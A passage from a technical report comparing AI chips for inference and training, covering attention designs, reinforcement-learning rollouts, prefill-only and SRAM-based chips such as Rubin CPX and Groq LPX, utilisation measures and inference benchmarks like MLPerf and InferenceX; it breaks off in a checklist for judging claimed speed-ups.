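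The design of a model's attention can also affect which resource limits decode. In grouped-query attention, a common design, a few of the model's attention heads share each part of the cache. For Qwen3 235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, the chip does 32 operations per byte of cache at 8 bits. This is well below the H20's ridge point of 74, so memory bandwidth is the limit. In DeepSeek's multi-head latent attention (MLA), all the heads share one compressed cache. This saves memory, but the chip does 512 operations per byte, so arithmetic limits the H20 in this part of decode even with a small batch.

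StepFun estimated the effect on costs, assuming that each chip is fully used and that an H800 rents for $2.00 an hour and an H20 for $0.80.

| Attention cost per million output tokens, 8,000-token contexts | H800 | H20 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 (MLA) | $0.054 | $0.128 |
| Qwen3 235B (grouped-query) | $0.135 | $0.054 |

Which chip is cheaper depends on the model, even though both models are mixtures of experts and both jobs are decode. These costs are theoretical, but Meng and Pan (2026), in *GQLA*, measured a similar pattern. Their attention design can run in two equivalent ways, one with a compact cache and more arithmetic, the other with a larger cache and less arithmetic. In single-chip tests, the compact-cache version was faster on the H800, and the larger-cache version was faster on an H20 with upgraded memory.

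The limit also depends on how operators divide the work among chips. When they split MLA by attention head, every chip needs a full copy of the cache. Liu calculates that 16 H20s running a 671-billion-weight DeepSeek model this way could hold only about 70 requests of 8,000 tokens. Assigning whole requests to different chips would raise that to about 644, but splitting by head would give a single user tokens 2.4 times as fast.

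Measurements of DeepSeek's models on H20s are consistent with this. *Together with SGLang* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes serving DeepSeek R1, which uses MLA, at the Chinese payments company Ant Group. Each eight-chip H20 server processed 16,500 input tokens per second or produced 5,700 output tokens per second. A few months earlier, LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) had reported 52,300 input and 22,300 output tokens per second for an H100 server, 3.2 times as much input and 3.9 times as much output.

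The tests were not matched, since LMSYS used inputs of 2,000 tokens while Ant Group used 4,096 and had to meet limits on the delay per token. Even so, the H100's large lead in output casts doubt on the idea that the H20 is generally better at decode. The H20 may have fallen behind because its throughput levels off as batch size grows. Going from 32 to 48 requests per chip raised throughput only from 675 to 714 tokens per second, and Zhang and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to saturated computation and communication.

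### Long agent contexts

Long contexts can help or hurt the H20, again depending on the attention design. Quilici and colleagues replayed agent sessions with a median input of 88,000 tokens. At that length, the 70-billion-weight model needs 14.4 GB of cache per request. One H20 could hold one such request, but an H100 could not hold any.

Eight H20s could hold 48 of these requests, and eight H100s could hold 39. With so few requests, reading the caches takes much longer than the arithmetic, and the H20 group is faster again, at about 2,020 tokens per second compared with 1,650 for the H100 group. The H100 group was twice as fast at 4,096 tokens but is 18% slower here.

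But agents also need prefill. Suppose a stored cache covers 90% of the input, and the chips must process 8,800 new tokens and then write 413, the median output in those sessions. The new input takes about 0.52 seconds of server time on the H20 server and the output takes 0.20 seconds. On the H100 server, they take 0.08 and 0.25 seconds. The H100 server therefore completes more than twice as many turns, although it is slower at decode, and including attention arithmetic would widen its lead. The obvious remedy is to run prefill on one kind of chip and decode on another.

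Somala accepts that MLA makes short and medium contexts more dependent on arithmetic, but argues that long contexts make memory the limit again, which would favour older chips. The argument is right about memory capacity but doubtful about bandwidth because, as StepFun points out, the operations per byte of cache do not change with context length. A longer context makes attention a larger share of the work, and with MLA that work needs more arithmetic per byte than an H20 can supply. It also needs more than Nvidia's older A800 and Huawei's Ascend 910B can supply, whose ridge points are 156 and 175 operations per byte.

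LMSYS's *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (2026) shows how much memory capacity matters when inputs are extremely long. The tests used a 141 GB version of the H20 for decode. With inputs of about 4,000 tokens and 32 requests per chip, each chip produced 703 tokens per second. With inputs of 1 million tokens, each chip could hold only four requests, and its output fell to 177 tokens per second. Two software changes, storing expert weights in 4 bits and keeping a more compact record of the context, had nearly quadrupled the room for caches. Without them, a chip could hold only one request of that length.

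### Reinforcement learning

Inference is also part of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the training system adjusts the weights to make successful attempts more likely. Generating the attempts, called rollouts, is ordinary inference. The model changes after each update, so it has to keep producing new rollouts.

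Rollouts often take most of the time in reinforcement learning. *Rollout Efficiency in Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026) collects earlier measurements of about 70%, 85% and, for long outputs, over 90% of each training step. Its own tests found 49% and 58%. *PEARL* (2026) trained an 8-billion-weight model on software tasks and found that rollouts took 81.8% of the time, even with four times as many GPUs assigned to them as to the weight updates. Rollouts would make up a much smaller share of operations than of time, because decode leaves much of a chip's arithmetic capacity idle.

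In *AReaL-Hex*, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) measured rollout generation and training on H20s and H800s, using models of 1.5 to 14 billion weights that were being trained on mathematics. At rents of $1.85 an hour for the H20 and $5.28 for the H800, the H20 generated 2.72 times as many rollout tokens per dollar as the H800, while the H800 processed 3.12 times as many training tokens per dollar.

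Combining these ratios with the rental prices gives the output per chip. An H20 generated about 95% as many rollout tokens as an H800 but processed only about 11% as many training tokens. Its bandwidth suggests 119% for rollouts and its peak arithmetic speed suggests 15% for training, so it fell short on both. Bandwidth is still a far better guide to rollout output than peak arithmetic speed is.

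The value of an H20 for reinforcement learning therefore depends on how time is split between rollouts and training. If rollouts take 70% of the time on a cluster of H800s, and the two stages run one after the other, the same number of H20s would take about 3.4 times as long. If rollouts take 90%, the H20s would take about 1.8 times as long. Comparing peak FLOPs would give 6.7 times in both cases.

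A mixture of chips can be better still. Yan and colleagues compared three clusters with roughly the same rent: 32 H800s, 88 H20s, and a mix of 24 of each that ran rollouts on the H20s and weight updates on the H800s. Both single-type clusters took at least 1.49 times as long as the mixed one. *StreamRL* (2025) moved the rollouts for a 7-billion-weight model from H800s to H20s in another data centre and got 1.23 to 1.31 times the throughput for the same hardware cost. The models in both studies were small by current standards, and the work might divide differently for larger ones.

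### Common errors

Speed with a single user can understate the difference between chips. LMSYS got 271 tokens per second for one user from eight 141 GB H20s, and cites 383.7 for Nvidia's B300. The B300 was only 1.42 times as fast, though it has 1.67 times the bandwidth and 45.6 times the peak arithmetic speed (FP4 compared with the H20's FP8). Single-user speed matters for a service that must answer one person as quickly as possible, but most services handle many requests at once, and then the B300 can use much more of its arithmetic capacity. Larger batches help even the H20, whose output per chip in a 32-chip set-up rose from 75 tokens per second with one request per chip to 703 with 32.

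Comparing chips by memory bandwidth alone can mislead because it ignores memory capacity. According to IFP, the H100 and H200 contain the same logic die, so they differ mainly in memory. The H200 has 43% more bandwidth, but in SemiAnalysis' Llama 3.3 70B benchmark it produced 79% to 115% more tokens per chip, depending on the speed each user required. Its 76% larger memory, which leaves room for more requests, probably explains much of the difference.

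The effect can be larger when a model does not fit on one server. DeepSeek R1's 671 billion weights take 671 GB at FP8, more than the 640 GB of eight H100s but well within the 1,128 GB of eight H200s. SemiAnalysis' *Running DeepSeek R1 on H100* reports 74 tokens per second per chip when each user gets 50 tokens per second, while its *Running DeepSeek R1 on H200* reports 982 at the same speed per user. Different serving software accounts for some of that thirteenfold gap. Without the speed requirement, the H200's highest throughput was only about twice the H100's.

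Arithmetic, rather than bandwidth, can also limit inference. Zhang and colleagues reached this limit when they tested speculative decoding on H20s. In this technique, a small helper predicts several tokens ahead and the main model checks the predictions together, which requires extra arithmetic but fewer memory reads. With one request per chip, predicting further ahead raised output by 21%, from 43 to 52 tokens per second. With 32 requests, it cut output by 18%, from 675 to 554, because the chip no longer had spare arithmetic capacity for wrong predictions.

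## Chips designed for one part of inference

Many operators now use disaggregated serving, which runs prefill on one group of chips and decode on another. A prefill chip processes the prompt and builds its KV cache, then sends the cache over a network to a decode chip, which generates the answer.

Operators first ran prefill and decode on separate groups of identical chips, to stop the two stages from interfering with each other. If one group does both, a long prompt that arrives during decode either waits, which delays the start of its answer, or interrupts the answers already under way. Patel, Nishball and Chen (2025) report in *Another Giant Leap* that separation helps a lot only for some combinations of input and output length. They also report that identical chips still leave much of the hardware idle, since prefill needs little memory bandwidth and decode needs little arithmetic.

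Moving the cache usually takes little time. For the 70-billion-weight model in the H20 example, a 10,000-token prompt produces 1.6 GB of cache. A 100 GB/s network carries that in 16 milliseconds, while an H100 needs 0.7 seconds to compute it. Over a 1 GB/s network, the transfer would take longer than the prefill, so a prefill chip's usefulness also depends on the network.

### Rubin CPX

Once the stages run on separate chips, a designer can leave out of each chip whatever its stage doesn't need. In September 2025, Nvidia announced such a chip for prefill, the Rubin CPX. It is meant to work alongside Nvidia's general-purpose Rubin GPU, the R200. Nvidia (2025) advertised 30,000 TFLOP/s at FP4 for the CPX. That figure assumes sparsity, and Patel and colleagues put the dense peak at 20,000 TFLOP/s.

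| | Rubin CPX, 2025 design | R200 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense FP4 peak (TFLOP/s) | 20,000 | 33,300 |
| Memory | 128 GB GDDR7 | 288 GB HBM4 |
| Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | 2 | 20.5 |
| Ridge point at FP4 (operations per byte) | 10,000 | 1,620 |
| Fastest link to other chips, each way (TB/s) | about 0.125 | 1.8 |

The CPX has 60% of the R200's arithmetic speed but only a tenth of its bandwidth. That bandwidth is enough for prefill with long prompts. In a dense model with 4-bit weights, each prompt token adds four operations per byte of weights, so a prompt of about 2,500 tokens reaches the CPX's very high ridge point. Decode for a single user is limited by bandwidth, so with the 70-billion-weight model at 4 bits, the CPX could produce at most 57 tokens per second and the R200 at most 586.

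The savings come mainly from memory and the links between chips. The CPX has less memory than the R200 and uses GDDR7, the memory in graphics cards, which costs less than half as much per gigabyte as HBM. Patel and colleagues therefore estimate that the CPX's memory costs a fifth as much as the R200's. The CPX also has no NVLink, Nvidia's fast connection between chips, which they estimate costs about $8,000 per GPU.

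Large models still need several CPXs. DeepSeek V3 takes 335 GB at 4 bits, so operators would use pipeline parallelism, giving each chip some of the model's layers and passing every token from chip to chip. Each token needs only a 7 kB message between chips. Patel and colleagues calculate that the CPX's link could carry 18.3 million tokens per second, while its arithmetic units could process about 268,000. This overstates the margin because it assumes one chip does the arithmetic for the whole model. If four chips shared the layers, each link would carry up to four times as many tokens, but would still have about 17 times the capacity it needed. The drawback is a longer wait for the first token.

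Huawei has divided its Ascend 950 in a similar way, into the 950PR for prefill and the 950DT for decode.

It is unclear whether the CPX will ever go on sale. Nvidia originally expected it at the end of 2026. In March 2026 it was missing from the company's roadmap (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia removes Rubin CPX accelerators from its roadmap*, 2026), and chips based on technology from the start-up Groq had appeared in its place. Wccftech's *NVIDIA's Rubin CPX Is Off the Roadmap, Replaced by Groq LPUs* described it as delayed, perhaps until 2028. According to PC Gamer's *It looks like Nvidia's AI inference GPU won't see the light*, the Korean publication The Elec found no sign of orders for the necessary circuit boards and memory, and reported that the industry considered the project effectively cancelled.

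Then, around the start of September, the analyst Ming-Chi Kuo said that Nvidia had restarted the project with a different design. According to 李's *郭明錤：英伟达重启推理预填充优化芯片Rubin CPX项目*, on the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, the new version would have 168 GB of HBM4, arithmetic speed close to a standard Rubin GPU's, and its own racks, with production starting in early 2027. But in mid-November, *NVIDIA Rubin HPC GPU* (2026), a short item on the Hungarian news site HardverFokusz.hu, said that Nvidia had confirmed that the CPX was cancelled. Both reports could be true if Nvidia dropped the GDDR7 design and kept the HBM4 one, but neither is strong evidence. For now, it seems best to treat the 2025 specifications as describing a design, not a product.

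### The same money spent three ways

The 2025 design still shows how a chip's value depends on the chips it is paired with. Suppose a service runs the 70-billion-weight model with 4-bit weights and arithmetic, and each request has 10,000 tokens of input and 500 of output. Nvidia never published a price for the CPX, so suppose also that an R200 costs three times as much as a CPX.

Prefill takes 1,400 trillion operations per request. At peak speed, a CPX can handle 14.3 requests per second and an R200 23.8.

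For decode, the weights take 35 GB and each request needs up to 1.72 GB of cache. An R200 therefore has room for 147 requests. Reading the weights and caches takes 13.75 milliseconds per step, and 500 steps take 6.9 seconds, so the chip completes 21.4 requests per second. A CPX has room for only 54 requests and takes 63 milliseconds per step, so it completes 1.7 per second.

The table compares three groups that cost the same.

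| Group | Peak FP4 (PFLOP/s) | Memory bandwidth (TB/s) | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 CPXs | 720 | 72 | 55 |
| 12 R200s | 400 | 246 | 135 |
| 12 CPXs for prefill, 8 R200s for decode | 506 | 188 | 171 |

The mixed group serves 27% more requests than the R200s and three times as many as the CPXs. Ranking the groups by peak FLOPs would put the CPXs first, even though they serve the fewest requests, and ranking them by bandwidth would put the R200s ahead of the mixed group.

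The gain depends heavily on the workload. If answers grow from 500 to 2,000 tokens, the same mixed group completes about 40 requests per second and the 12 R200s complete 49. Decode is then most of the work, so the CPXs sit idle more than three-quarters of the time. Using them for decode as well would raise the mixed group's rate only to about 43. A group of 11 R200s and three CPXs would beat the 12 R200s on the longer answers, but only by about 7%.

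This is a problem for anyone who buys the two chips in a fixed ratio. One of the racks Nvidia planned in 2025 contained 144 CPXs and 72 R200s. Patel and colleagues considered the fixed ratio a key disadvantage, because the best ratio changes with the model, the network and the response times customers expect. Nvidia also planned a separate rack of CPXs that buyers could add as needed. According to Kuo, the new version comes only in separate racks, with a recommended ratio of one CPX to one Rubin GPU.

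The CPX has 60% of the R200's arithmetic speed, so if both chips reach the same share of their peaks, the CPX is the cheaper way to do prefill only if it costs less than 60% as much. Patel and colleagues doubt that the CPX could sustain close to its peak at the 800 watts they estimate for it. If they are right, it would have to be cheaper still.

### Chips without HBM

Some designs for fast decode use no HBM. They keep the weights in static random-access memory (SRAM) on the processor itself. Ordinary processors use small amounts of SRAM as a cache. SRAM is extremely fast, but each bit typically takes six transistors, so a chip can't hold much of it.

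Groq, founded by the former Google engineer Jonathan Ross, built its language processing unit (LPU) this way. Nvidia obtained the technology in a $20 billion deal in December 2025 and now sells it as the Groq 3 LPX, a rack of 256 LPUs. Each LPU has 500 MB of SRAM with 150 TB/s of bandwidth, according to Nvidia. 3DTested's *Nvidia Groq 3 LPU and Groq LPX racks join Rubin platform* lists 288 GB and 22 TB/s for a Rubin GPU, a slightly higher bandwidth figure than the one Nvidia gave in 2025. The LPU has about seven times the bandwidth of the GPU but less than 1/500 of the memory.

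A table of HBM bandwidth would correctly list the LPU at zero, but that figure doesn't measure how fast the chip can fetch weights, because they are stored in a different memory. Comparisons should use the bandwidth of whichever memory holds the weights and caches during the job.

An LPU also needs very little batching because of its high bandwidth. An LPX rack has an FP8 peak of 315,000 TFLOP/s and a total bandwidth of 40,000 TB/s, so its ridge point is about 8 operations per byte. With 8-bit weights, four simultaneous requests are enough to reach that point. An H100 needs about 300 at the same precision.

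Bandwidth figures are harder to apply to processors from the American company Cerebras. It makes each one from most of a silicon wafer, which other companies would cut into dozens of chips, and it now serves models for OpenAI, as Peake notes in *AI Chip Architectures*. Cerebras lists its WSE-3 processor, released in 2024, at 44 GB of SRAM and 21,000 TB/s of bandwidth. Counting only HBM gives the WSE-3 no bandwidth, while counting SRAM gives it more than 6,000 times the bandwidth of an H100. The second figure is also misleading because the WSE-3 is far larger and more expensive, so a comparison per dollar or per watt makes more sense than one per chip. A single WSE-3 also can't hold the 70-billion-weight model at 8 bits, so an operator would need at least two.

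Limited memory capacity is the main weakness of all these designs. Tom's Hardware's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026) calculates that a model with 31 billion weights needs about 62 LPUs at FP8. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion weights, would need 1,600 LPUs at 4 bits, or more than six racks, while three Rubin GPUs could just hold it. Neither LPU count leaves room for caches. The 70-billion-weight model fits in one LPX rack at FP8, but the remaining 58 GB would hold the caches of only four agent sessions at 88,000 tokens each.

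Nvidia splits decode between GPUs and LPUs. According to daily.dev's *Inside NVIDIA Groq 3 LPX*, Rubin GPUs handle prefill and the attention part of decode, which needs the caches, while LPUs handle the feed-forward and expert layers, which need only weights. The large and growing caches stay in HBM, and the weights that every token needs stay in SRAM. The LPUs can also draft tokens for speculative decoding.

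Splitting each layer between GPUs and LPUs ties the two kinds of chip together much more closely than separating prefill from decode does. A prefill chip sends its cache once per request, whereas Nvidia describes GPUs and LPUs as jointly computing every layer, so each token has to cross between them twice per layer. A model with 80 layers needs 160 crossings per token. If each took two microseconds, the crossings alone would limit a user to about 3,000 tokens per second, unless the system processed several tokens in one pass. Connection delay can therefore matter more than either chip's specifications.

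### The August 2026 benchmark

At the Hot Chips conference in August 2026, Nvidia presented the first independent test of the LPX. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measured 3,431 output tokens per second on Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight Google model, with a context of 100,000 tokens. The fastest public service reached about 870.

Tom's Hardware points out that the conditions were not equal. The LPX ran on a private, pre-release service that handled one request at a time, and its result was the median of 50 consecutive requests. The public services shared their hardware among many customers. Nvidia also demonstrated 10,996 tokens per second on a model of the same size, but its presenter called that figure self-reported.

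The test is good evidence that an LPX can answer a single user very quickly, though its fourfold lead is partly due to the system being otherwise idle. The test doesn't show how many users the rack could serve at that speed, so it can't be used to estimate the cost per token. Gemma 4 31B is also a dense model small enough to fit in one rack, so the test doesn't cover the LPX's weakest area, which a mixture-of-experts model with a trillion weights would test.

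The result is also far below what bandwidth alone would suggest. At 3,431 tokens per second, each token takes 291 microseconds, but a rack with 40,000 TB/s could read 31 GB of weights in less than one microsecond. Reading the cache takes some of the remaining time. Much of the rest is probably delay that adds up because layers run one after another and each message between LPUs takes 350 nanoseconds. SRAM bandwidth is therefore a poor guide to the chip's actual speed, although it explains why memory no longer limits it.

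### Scoring a part of a system

A specialised chip should therefore be scored as part of a system on a stated workload, including how much of the input is already cached. The score should be reported with the partner hardware, the ratio of specialised to partner hardware, and the link between them. The ratio is easy to overlook for the LPX because, as ServeTheHome reports, Nvidia lets buyers decide how many LPX racks to add to their Rubin racks.

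An analyst can value one part of a system by comparing the system's output with and without it. In the example with 500-token answers, eight R200s on their own serve 90 requests per second. Adding 12 CPXs raises that to 171, a gain of 81, but the same 12 CPXs on their own would serve only 18. Each CPX is therefore worth 0.6 of an R200 when used alongside the R200s, and 0.14 without them.

The higher value equals the ratio of the two chips' peak FLOPs, because a CPX in the mixed group does only prefill. Peak FLOPs give the correct value for a CPX when it is paired with enough decode chips, but overstate it by a factor of more than four when the CPX is used alone. Analysts can rarely tell from sales figures how a CPX is being used, so those who have only sales figures should give both values.

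## Measuring delivered performance

A chip's delivered performance is the rate at which it completes a stated job with stated software. For training, developers usually report it as a share of peak FLOP/s. For inference they report tokens per second, which can vary sixtyfold on the same kind of machine depending on how many requests it handles at once.

### Two measures of utilisation

Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is the share of peak FLOP/s that a system spends on the arithmetic the model requires:

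MFU = tokens per second × operations per token ÷ total peak FLOP/s

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual estimate of operations per token in training:

6 × weights + 12 × layers × model width × sequence length

The six is made up of two operations per weight for the model to make its prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the weights. The second term covers attention. For a mixture-of-experts model, only the active weights count.

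*Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) applies this method to a model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096, sequences of 8,192 tokens and about 7.5 billion weights, excluding those in the table that converts tokens into numbers. The weights account for 45.0 billion operations per token and attention for 12.9 billion, a total of 57.9 billion. The chip is Nvidia's GB200, which has a dense 16-bit peak of 2,500 TFLOP/s. If one chip processed 20,000 tokens per second, it would do 1,158 TFLOP/s of required arithmetic, and its MFU would be 46%.

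That percentage depends on how attention is counted and which peak is used. The formula counts attention between every pair of tokens, but a language model compares each token only with earlier ones, so about half of that work is unnecessary. Counting only the necessary half would lower the MFU to 41%. The choice of peak matters more. *Format-Aware Fusion* trains partly in FP4 but divides by the 16-bit peak so that runs at different precisions can be compared. Dividing by the FP4 peak, which is four times as high, would reduce the 46% to less than 12%.

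The equivalent for memory is bandwidth utilisation:

Bandwidth utilisation = bytes the job must read per step × steps per second ÷ peak memory bandwidth

Suppose an H100 runs the 70-billion-weight model from the H20 comparison for one user and produces 30 tokens per second. It reads 70 GB for each token, or 2.1 TB/s, which is 63% of its peak bandwidth, but its MFU is 0.2%. Memory bandwidth would limit even perfect software to 48 tokens per second, so the low MFU doesn't mean that the operator has set the system up badly. MFU is therefore a useful measure for training and prefill, and bandwidth utilisation is a useful measure for decode with few users.

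### What training runs achieve

*The Hitchhiker's Guide* recommends aiming for an MFU above 40% in training. Several recent runs got about half of that.

| Model | Chips | MFU |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B, further training on Turkish legal text | H100, up to 400 | 20.3–20.7% (median) |
| Qwen3 4B, same project | H100 | 18.7% (median) |
| EngGPT2, main training stage | A100, 235,000 chip-hours | 21% average, 31% at best |
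| Beam | B300 | 21% in steady running, 18% over all steps |
| RankMixer, a recommender model | A800, 6 | 1.43% |

The Qwen3 figures come from *Mecellem Models* (2026), and the others from *EngGPT2* (2026), the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) and *EvoSkillRec* (2026). The recommender's very low figure is typical of such models because they mostly look up stored values and do little arithmetic. Workload also affects MFU among language models. EngGPT2's MFU fell to 8% in a later stage that masked parts of the text and processed data in less regular ways.

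Larger clusters add further losses. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* puts communication overhead at 10–15% on 64 GPUs, and idle time at 15–25% when operators split a model's layers into four successive groups. On 512 GPUs, placing a job on randomly chosen servers can make it two to three times slower. Leading developers seldom publish their MFU, so there is little basis for assuming that their runs also reach only 20%.

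A cluster with an MFU of 40% trains a model as fast as one with twice the peak FLOP/s and an MFU of 20%. Utilisation also matters when regulators ask how much computing a model took. *EngGPT2* reports 5.7 × 10²² operations in total, far below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. Multiplying the chip-hours of the main stage by the A100's peak would overstate the operations in that stage almost fivefold.

### The MI300X's missing half

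AMD's MI300X, released in late 2023, has a 16-bit peak of 1,307 TFLOP/s, a third higher than the H100's. *AMD MI300X GPU Performance Analysis* (Ambati and Diep, 2025) tested the chip's arithmetic, memory and links for language-model inference and found that it reached about 45% of peak FLOP/s. A survey, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), cites independent tests in which the chip reached about 620 TFLOP/s, or 47% of peak, making it slower in practice than the H100.

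Those rates are for large matrix multiplications, and the gap can be wider for complete jobs. In *AI Application Benchmarking* (2026), an H100 processed 30,300 training tokens per second and an H200 processed 34,100. An MI300X at its highest power setting processed about 16,800, although it has the highest peak FLOP/s of the three.

The survey attributes the shortfall to AMD's software, but *Chopper* (2025) identifies another cause. It traced the training of an 8-billion-weight Llama model on eight MI300Xs and found that reduced clock frequency was the largest source of the gap between theoretical and observed performance. Peak performance is calculated at the chip's top frequency, but chips slow down under heavy load to stay within their power limits. Better software can recover some of this loss, but probably not all of it.

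AMD now publishes two measures besides peak FLOPs. *Posts by Evan Masters*, on AMD's developer blog, defines "max-achievable FLOPs" as the highest sustained rate across a range of matrix sizes. It defines "typical attained FLOPs", introduced in October 2026, as an average over a fixed set of multiplications. AMD chooses that set before testing, so it can't pick the sizes that happen to run fastest.

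### Why an inference result is a curve

The industry consortium MLCommons published results from its MLPerf Endpoints benchmark in November 2026 for Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, the rack system built around the Rubin GPU. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) highlights two of these results.

| Simultaneous requests | Output tokens per second, total | Output tokens per second, each user | Time to first token, 90th percentile |
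|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 804 | 161 | 0.2 seconds |
| 1,536 | 48,929 | 32 | 9.2 seconds |

The busier setting produces 61 times as many tokens, but each user receives them at a fifth of the speed, and one request in ten takes more than nine seconds to begin returning an answer. Total output rises with the number of requests until the system is saturated, according to MLCommons' *MLPerf Endpoints*. Many other settings lie between the two rows, so the full result is a curve of total throughput against interactivity, the speed each user receives.

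Interactivity has two definitions. SemiAnalysis' *About InferenceX* distinguishes the rate at which tokens arrive once an answer has begun from the rate over the whole request, including the initial wait. If a user waits 9.2 seconds and then receives 444 tokens at 50 per second, the rate by the second definition is under 25 tokens per second.

Which of two systems performs better can depend on how many requests they handle at once. Artificial Analysis (2025) found that H100 and H200 systems typically answered faster with few simultaneous requests, while MI300X systems reached higher total throughput with many. A buyer choosing between them would have needed to know how many simultaneous requests to expect.

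Comparing systems at the same interactivity avoids this problem but can produce surprisingly large ratios. vLLM (2026), an open-source project for serving models, reports that a Rubin GPU had 7.8 times the throughput of a GB200 at the same interactivity, although Rubin has only 5 times the FP4 speed and about 2.4 times the memory bandwidth.

Suppose, for example, that users need a token every 20 milliseconds and the older chip takes 15 milliseconds to read the weights, leaving 5 milliseconds to read the KV caches. A chip with 2.4 times the bandwidth reads the weights in 6.25 milliseconds, which leaves 13.75 milliseconds for the caches, and it reads those 2.4 times as fast too. It can therefore serve 6.6 times as many requests, if their caches fit in memory. If users accepted a token every 100 milliseconds, the advantage would shrink to 2.6 times, so the choice of speed target can matter more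 than the difference in hardware.

### Goodput

Goodput is the number of requests per second that meet every latency target the operator has set. Nexithon Technologies gives the example of a first token within 500 milliseconds and later tokens no more than 50 milliseconds apart. At 1,536 requests, the Rubin system's later tokens average about 31 milliseconds apart, which is within the target, but at least a tenth of its requests miss the first-token target by a wide margin. Admitting more requests might raise throughput but lower goodput.

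The storage company WEKA and the cloud company Nebius replayed 512 simultaneous coding sessions on an eight-chip B300 server for eight hours per set-up. Keeping old KV caches on shared flash storage, instead of only in HBM, raised output per GPU-hour 3.7-fold and the share of successful requests that got their first token within five seconds from 44% to 97%. If answers were equally long on average, output that met this target rose about eightfold. WEKA sells such storage, so the test probably shows it in a favourable setting.

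Goodput depends on the latency targets as well as the system. According to Nexithon Technologies, the TaiChi serving system's developers found that running prefill and decode on the same chips works better when the first-token target is strict and the target for later tokens is loose. Separate groups of chips work better in the opposite case. A goodput figure is therefore hard to interpret without its targets, just as a throughput figure is hard to interpret without its interactivity.

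### The main benchmarks

MLPerf Inference, also from MLCommons, collects results that companies submit for a fixed set of models. The version 6.0 tests, published in April 2026, included DeepSeek R1, GPT-OSS 120B, a video generator and a recommender. In the offline scenario all requests are available at once, while the server and interactive scenarios set latency limits. Nvidia reported 2.49 million tokens per second for DeepSeek R1 offline, 1.56 million in the server scenario and 0.25 million in the interactive one, though the entries may have used systems of different sizes.

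MLPerf Inference version 6.1 added tests of answering from retrieved documents and of agents on small devices (Digital Matters, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, 2026). It also included the first Vera Rubin results and an AMD entry with 512 MI355X chips (Schilling, *MLPerf Inference v6.1*, on the German site Hardwareluxx). Submitters choose which tests to enter and how many chips to use, so direct comparisons are often unavailable. For example, The Decoder notes that Nvidia's 288-GPU results in version 6.0 had no AMD counterpart. Each scenario also measures performance at only one operating point.

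MLPerf Endpoints addresses that last weakness by testing a service at many levels of concurrency. MLCommons released a demonstration version in March 2026 with submissions from AMD, Intel, Google, Krai and Nvidia, according to its *Benchmark Suite Results*. Companies can now add results continuously. Version 1.0 replays coding sessions and business workflows. Nvidia (2026) describes contexts whose median length grows from about 30,000 tokens at the first response to about 200,000 by the 300th. The benchmark checks the model's tool calls against reference values, and a separate coding test shows whether serving the model faster has made its output worse.

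Endpoints verifies a system's total throughput, but not necessarily its throughput per chip. When CoreWeave, a cloud company, quoted 6,496 tokens per second per GPU from its July result, it had to label that figure unverified.

SemiAnalysis runs its InferenceX benchmark on more than 1,000 chips, including Nvidia and AMD GPUs, Google's TPU7x and OpenAI's Jalapeño, but none from Huawei. Each result links to a public log and the script that produced it, so anyone with the same hardware can repeat the test. Some tests use fixed lengths, such as 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. The AgentX tests replay 393 sessions recorded from Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Benchmark Datasets* gives a median of 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens per request, and 44% of the sessions include subagents, which work on parts of a task in parallel. The median input is longer than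 the 88,000 tokens that Quilici and colleagues reported for their DeepSeek runs.

AgentX replaces the original text with synthetic tokens to protect privacy, but keeps the lengths, the pauses and the pattern of cache reuse. Because the tokens are synthetic, it can't test answer quality. Speculative decoding would also behave unnaturally on them, so AgentX imposes a success rate measured elsewhere.

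InferenceX's summary figures should be read with care. SemiAnalysis' *Running Kimi K3 on GB200 NVL72* lists 4,579 tokens per second per GPU at a speed of 50 tokens per second per user. The Endpoints result for the newer GB300, on the same model and at a similar speed per user, works out to 46 output tokens per second per GPU. The hundredfold gap probably arises because SemiAnalysis also counts input tokens, most of them already cached. The SemiAnalysis page also lists a best time per output token of 0.0 milliseconds, which is impossible, so anyone relying on an extreme value should check the run that produced it.

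TEAS Bench comes from EPCC and other researchers at the University of Edinburgh and Imperial College London, and is funded by the British research agency ARIA. It times the whole system, including the CPUs that run an agent's tools, and separates time spent waiting for tools from time spent computing. According to EPCC, it covers Nvidia and AMD GPUs as well as chips from Tenstorrent and Cerebras, which few other benchmarks include. It uses accuracy only to confirm that a run finished properly. Its developers plan to add measured energy use and to test each configuration more times.

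### The effect of software

Through software changes alone, Nvidia raised throughput on its GB300 NVL72 by up to 2.7 times between MLPerf Inference 5.1 (September 2025) and 6.0 (April 2026). By comparison, peak FP16 speed rises by about 27% in six months on the trend that Del Sozzo and colleagues found. The GB300 was new in 2025, and such large gains are unlikely to continue through a chip's life.

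AMD reported in 2025 that the MI300X ran inference 3.5 times as fast and training 3 times as fast with version 7 of ROCm, AMD's software for programming GPUs, as with version 6, on average across common models. The training gain must come mostly from work other than large matrix multiplications, because tripling the 620 TFLOP/s that independent tests measured for those would exceed the chip's peak.

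How operators arrange the work can matter just as much. NVIDIA's *Kimi-K2.5 Feature-Stack Benchmark* compared four set-ups running the same model and agent sessions on the same 24 GB200 chips. The basic set-up sent requests to each server in turn. The most elaborate separated prefill from decode, sent each session to chips that already held its cache, used speculative decoding and moved old caches out of HBM. It delivered roughly three times the basic set-up's throughput per GPU, and each user received tokens faster.

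Benchmarks can prompt improvements. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 changes to public serving software that were guided by the AgentX benchmark. They expect most of the gains to carry over to real traffic because the benchmark's sessions come from real use.

### Checking a claimed speed-up

A claimed speed-up says something about the hardware only if the two tests match in these respects:

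- **Model.** Both systems should run the same model with the same serving options, such as speculative decoding.
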